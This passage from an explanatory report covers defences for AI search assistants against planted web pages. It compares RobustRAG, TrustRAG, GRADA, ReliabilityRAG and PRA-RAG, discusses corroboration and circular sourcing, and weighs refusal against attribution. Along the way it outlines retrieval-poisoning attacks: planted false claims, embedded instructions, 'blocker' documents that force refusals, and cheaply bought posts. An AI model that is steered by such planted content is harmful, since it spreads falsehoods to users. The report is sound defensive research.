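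### Evidence that the measures work

In June 2026, Google began a spam update that enforces the policy on AI answers along with its other spam rules. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that the policy is hard to enforce against a single planted comment. Removing the whole thread would punish everyone else who posted there, so Google would have to find the individual comment.

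No published test seems to have tried the same planted claims on AI Overviews before and after the May clarification or the June update. Myle reports in *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* that AI Overviews now leave out obvious self-promotion but still cite manipulative sources. The article gives no test data. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant quoted in the article, compares Google's efforts to "playing whack-a-mole" because marketers move on to subtler methods.

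The evidence is better for older kinds of spam. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI search engines in which the search stage filtered out traditional ranking tricks, but manipulation aimed at the model still worked. Ratings of whole domains are also only partly reassuring, because a planted post on a well-rated site would not lower them. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that Bing returned the most credible domains, and that most AI search engines other than ChatGPT and Gemini scored between Bing and Google.

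A penalty in Google's results also doesn't necessarily carry over to other companies' assistants, as ChatGPT's many visits to Yesilyurt's demoted statistics site suggest.

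## Corroboration requirements as a defence

A new site has no history from which to judge its reputation, but an assistant can still compare the site's claims with other pages. A corroboration requirement allows the assistant to state a claim as fact only if enough independent sources support it. Counting the pages that support a claim is fairly easy, but checking whether they are independent is much harder, and most of the defences that researchers have tested don't do it.

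### What a vote can guarantee

Suppose an assistant retrieves nine pages about a bridge to find out when it opened. It gives the model one page at a time and gets nine answers. Seven are 1932 and two are 1937, so the assistant chooses 1932.

An attacker who replaces one of the nine pages can take a vote from 1932 and add one to 1937, which narrows the gap by two. If the winning answer has *a* votes, the runner-up has *b*, and the attacker replaces *m* pages, the winner is safe as long as

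*a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or 2*m* < *a* − *b*

Here the gap is 5, so changing the answer requires replacing three pages. Replacing two leaves the result at 5 against 4, and replacing three makes it 4 against 5.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, including instructions to the model, because the model never processes a planted page together with an honest one. But it protects the leading answer whether that answer is right or wrong, and in a data void the answer from the seller's post about Ulvexa leads by one vote to none.

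### RobustRAG

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, one page may produce "Mount Everest" and another "Everest is the highest", which a program would count as different answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, dealt with this in a system called RobustRAG. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for answering from retrieved text.)

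RobustRAG has the model answer from each page separately and ignores pages that don't contain an answer. It extracts keywords from the answers and keeps those found in the answers from enough different pages. The model then answers again using only those keywords. A second version, meant for longer texts, adds up the model's probabilities for the next word across all the pages. If the totals for the two most likely words are too close, it can use the word the model would choose without any pages.

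Xiang and colleagues tested the system with ten pages per question from Google Search, one of them planted. On questions about recent news, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters answered 69% correctly without the defence and 71% with it. When the planted page contained a false claim, accuracy fell to 16% without the defence but was 72% with it. The attacker's answer still appeared in 15% of responses with the defence, compared with 80% without it.

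For 38% of the questions, the researchers could also prove that no single planted page would make the answer wrong. They worked out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold, tried every combination, and checked the resulting answers. The provable figure is much lower than the test figure because the proof covers the worst possible page, not just the two known kinds of attack used in the tests. The provable figure fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of the ten pages.

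The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. It also reduced the quality of longer answers. Without an attack, the keyword version scored 65 out of 100 on short biographies, compared with 78 for the undefended system. Reading pages separately is also poorly suited to questions that need facts from more than one page.

The default settings for short answers can let an uncorroborated claim through in a data void. A keyword must come from at least 0.2 × *n* pages, up to a maximum of three, where *n* is the number of pages with an answer. With ten such pages, the keyword needs two, but with five or fewer, it needs only one. Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold so that the system doesn't discard every keyword when few pages are useful, but this removes the corroboration requirement when only the seller has written about a product. An operator who wanted corroboration would have to set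 a minimum of two pages and accept that some questions would get no answer.

### Similar pages as a warning sign

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against attackers who plant several pages. These pages are often generated in one batch, so their texts are very similar. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved pages into two clusters and discards any cluster whose pages are suspiciously similar. It also checks how many words the pages share, to avoid discarding honest pages when only one is false. The language model then writes out relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining pages, and selects which information to use.

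The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, as the planted share of the retrieved pages grew.

| Share of pages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 61% | 82% |
| 20% | 26% | 51% | 82% |
| 60% | 3% | 23% | 84% |
| 100% | 2% | 11% | 83% |

The last row's result is surprisingly good, given that every page was false. The right answers came largely from the model's training, since Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly with no pages. Checking pages against the model's memory works well for settled facts, but it can't confirm something that happened last week.

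*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned about in training. Even without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved pages, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Changing the threshold for what counts as a tight cluster did not solve the problem. Honest reports about a new event also resemble one another, so a filter that treats similarity as suspicious can remove the pages that would correct a false first report.

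### Similar pages as support

GRADA is based on the opposite assumption. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, noticed that attackers make a planted page resemble the question so that a search will find it, but the page often has little in common with the honest pages. GRADA therefore gives each pair of pages a link whose strength is

similarity of the two pages − 0.4 × (first page's similarity to the question + second page's similarity to the question)

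and sets negative values to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two honest pages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the question. Their link is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4. A planted page with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.35 to an honest page gets 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.4 = −0.21, so it has no link. GRADA then passes scores along the links repeatedly, much as Google's original PageRank method did with web links, and keeps the best five of ten pages.

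With GPT-3.5-Turbo and one planted page, the method cut the attack's success rate from 56% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 59% to 10% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. Without an attack, accuracy rose slightly on Natural Questions but fell from 64% to 50% on HotpotQA, where two useful pages may have little text in common. The method takes a fraction of a second because it compares texts without querying the model.

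Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA weakens as the number of planted pages grows, especially once they are the majority. Thirteen similar posts from one vendor could then raise one another's scores, whereas TrustRAG might discard them as a cluster. GRADA would probably keep a burst of honest news reports, but TrustRAG might drop them. Both methods rely on similarity, which shows that pages are related but not how.

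### Contradictions and majorities

ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, has the model answer from each page separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the method keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. The researchers prove that planted pages are very unlikely to be kept if they make up at most a fifth of a long list and the checker rarely makes mistakes. If the checker were perfect, the method would work against any minority of planted pages. It also handles longer answers better than RobustRAG, scoring 73 out of 100 on biographies with Llama 3.2 3B, while RobustRAG scored 56.

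But a page can go uncontradicted without having any support. If a parent asks about Ulvexa, the method removes pages about other sleep aids because they don't contain an answer. The largest consistent group is then the seller's post alone.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent defence, looks for a majority among combinations of pages. It retrieves eight pages, forms every possible group of three, and converts each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then selects a group near the centre of the majority and gives the model a weighted average of that group's three pages. Its guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of planted pages. With one planted page, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, which is enough. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee covers at most one planted page.

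Tan and colleagues compared several defences under the same conditions, with about 20% of the pages planted. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B.

| Question set and defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, none | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% |
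| Natural Questions, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| HotpotQA, none | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| HotpotQA, RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG let through the fewest false answers, but on HotpotQA it gave far fewer correct answers than RobustRAG. A low attack success rate can therefore accompany a large loss of useful answers. In these tests, the best defence depends on how much worse a planted answer is than an ordinary mistake or no answer.

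All these experiments planted pages directly in the system's collection or search results, mostly using small or older models and questions with short correct answers. A request for a good keyboard has no single correct answer to vote on. Li and colleagues add that such defences check for falsehoods, hidden instructions or planted answers, so they miss pages whose presentation, but not factual content, has been changed to win citations.

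### Two sources, or one source twice

The number of pages that make a claim is evidence for it only if the pages don't share their mistakes. Suppose two sources are each wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of claims. If one copies everything from the other, both are wrong on 10%, so the second source adds no evidence.

Partial copying gives an error rate between these figures. If the second source copies half of its claims and checks the rest independently, both sources are wrong 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of the time, so the copying removes half the benefit of a second source.

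Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent observations that *n* related ones are worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Thirteen posts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 13 ÷ 11.8 = 1.1 independent posts. Nobody knows *r* for a set of web pages, but the formula shows why more copies add little evidence. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) criticises existing methods of combining evidence for assuming that sources are independent or that their dependence follows a fixed pattern, when two sources may be independent on one question and share an origin on another.

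Copying also weakens the voting guarantee. If three honest websites repeat the Ulvexa trial from the seller's post, the seller has four votes after publishing one page. Two bloggers who have never read each other can also publish the same mistake if they ask the same assistant about Ulvexa, without knowing that they share a source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that three AI agents that share a model or a collection of documents may provide much less information than their three separate messages appear to.

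It is unclear whether models allow for this themselves. In the experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, agreeing messages together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that most models discount some repetition. But *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites one experiment in which word-for-word repetition from one source swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several, and another in which paraphrases changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of varied documents. When Chen, Ren and colleagues tested product recommendations, however, they found that repeating one institution's page made almost no difference. An operator can't count on the model to discount copies, so it makes sense to look for them before the model reads the pages.

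### Signs that pages share an origin

An operator can rarely prove that two pages are independent, but can look for signs that they aren't.

| Sign | How to check | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | Compare word sequences, and look for the same rare error | A language model can reword a post thirteen times in seconds |
| Tight posting times | Compare the times at which a crawler first saw the claim | Real news also causes a burst, and a patient vendor can spread posts over weeks |
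| Shared ownership | Compare company registers, domain records and advertising accounts | Domain records often hide the owner, and posting platforms don't reveal who pays an author |
| Citations leading to one origin | Follow each page's links and references back to the earliest page | Many pages name no source |

Nearly identical text and timing don't show that a claim is false. If 200 newspapers print the same Reuters report, their articles will match in both ways, and the report is probably true. The assistant should count the 200 copies as one source, with Reuters's reputation.

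*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that raises its confidence in a claim only if separate chains of sources express the same meaning. It borrows from the study of hadith (reports about the Prophet Muhammad), in which scholars examine the chain of people who passed on each report. The system does not count the chains' agreement if they lead back to the same source, use the same family of AI models, or contain a supporting source with too low a grade.

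In eight control cases, the system correctly did not raise its confidence. This shows that the rules work when the system has the right information about each chain, but not that it can discover a hidden connection on the open web. One test treated English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia as separate because different communities edit them, but editors of the simple version often adapt articles from the main one. *Grading the Narrators* acknowledges that this was not a clean test of independence.

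### How Wikipedia confirmed a made-up nickname

In circular sourcing, a claim seems to gain a second source, but that source took the claim from the first. Wikipedia is especially prone to this because its editors ask for published sources while journalists use Wikipedia for quick facts. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named the process "citogenesis" in 2011.

The New Yorker traced a well-known case in 2014. In July 2008, a student in New York edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say as a private joke that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Nobody removed the claim, and the name later appeared on hundreds of websites, in British newspapers including the Independent and the Daily Mail, and in a book from a university press. The Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence for the nickname.

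An assistant that found the Wikipedia article and the Telegraph would have counted two respectable sources with different owners and different text, posted two years apart. Three of the four signs in the table would have suggested that they were independent. The dates of the claim showed that they were not, because The New Yorker's search found no use of the name before the student's edit. Wikipedia's public edit history makes it possible to check when a claim was added, but on most other sites an assistant would need old copies of the page.

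In the bixonimania case, following the journal paper's reference would have led back to the fake preprint. A date check is harder to use on an ordinary new fact, because true claims also first appear on some page. The check can show where the claim started, but somebody still has to decide whether that page's author was in a position to know.

### When only one source exists

In a data void, a strict two-source rule blocks the first true warning about Ulvexa along with the seller's claims, as a strict reputation filter does.

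Suppose 100 new claims appear one morning, 90 true and 10 false. By evening, 20 of the true claims and one of the false ones have a second independent source. An assistant that requires two sources would repeat 21 claims, 95% of them true, compared with 90% if it repeated everything. It would avoid nine false claims but leave out 70 true ones, which may be worthwhile for medicines but not for football. Over the following days, it would leave out fewer true claims as other people confirmed them, so a corroboration requirement partly works like a delay window that ends when confirmation arrives.

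Some claims don't need a second source. A museum's own website is the best evidence of its opening hours, and a page that copied them would add no evidence. The seller of Ulvexa is likewise a good source for its price, but a bad one for its safety. The assistant therefore has to consider what each source is in a position to know, not just count the pages that agree.

An attacker can easily satisfy a rule that counts websites. Liu and colleagues bought posts on five platforms for $14, more than enough for a two-source rule. A website and many posts on X also supported the false name "Edward Crabtree" within a day of the Bondi Beach attack. The operator could make the test harder by requiring at least one source where the person making the claim could not simply have posted it, but that would again put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

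### Refusing, hedging or attributing

If a parent asks whether Ulvexa is safe and the seller's blog is the only source, the assistant can refuse to answer, hedge the claim or attribute it to the seller.

An assistant that refuses to answer avoids repeating a falsehood, but it also hides the most useful finding, that nobody except the seller seems to have written about the product. The parent may mistake the refusal for a technical fault and go directly to the blog. Attackers could also trigger the refusal rule on purpose to block answers. Tan and colleagues describe an attack in which one planted "blocker" document makes an undefended system decline to answer.

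A strict vote can create a similar weakness. To protect against two planted pages, an assistant might be designed to answer only if the lead is more than four votes. In the bridge example, a vote of 7 to 2 is enough. If an attacker replaces one page, the vote becomes 6 to 3 and the assistant gives no answer, even though the right one still leads by three. A company could use this to suppress an accurate report about its product without getting anyone to believe a false one.

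A hedge such as "Ulvexa may help children sleep" still repeats the claim. Readers can't tell from it that the evidence is a single blog post, because they see the same cautious wording about well-tested medicines. An attribution makes this clear: "The only page I found about Ulvexa is the seller's blog, which appeared on Monday. It describes a trial that I couldn't find anywhere else." The reader learns who made the claim, why they might be biased and what corroboration is missing. The attribution has to be in the text of the answer, since few users open the links.

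The closest evidence on how readers respond comes from a study of hedged answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test refusals or answers attributed to a single source, so the main argument for attribution is that it gives readers more information.

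Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false news headlines on social media had a warning, people rated false headlines without one as more accurate. If the effect carries over to AI answers, an assistant that flags only some single-source claims could lead readers to think it had checked the others. Guerra and colleagues found warnings in only about a quarter of the answers that used their planted pages, and this inconsistency could mislead readers in the same way.

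The right response also depends on what the user will do with the answer. A parent who reads that a claim comes only from the seller can ask a pharmacist before buying. But a traveller who asks for an airline's telephone number will probably call it even if the answer includes a warning. If the number appears only on a forum or a hacked university page, the assistant should leave it out and direct the traveller to the airline's own website.
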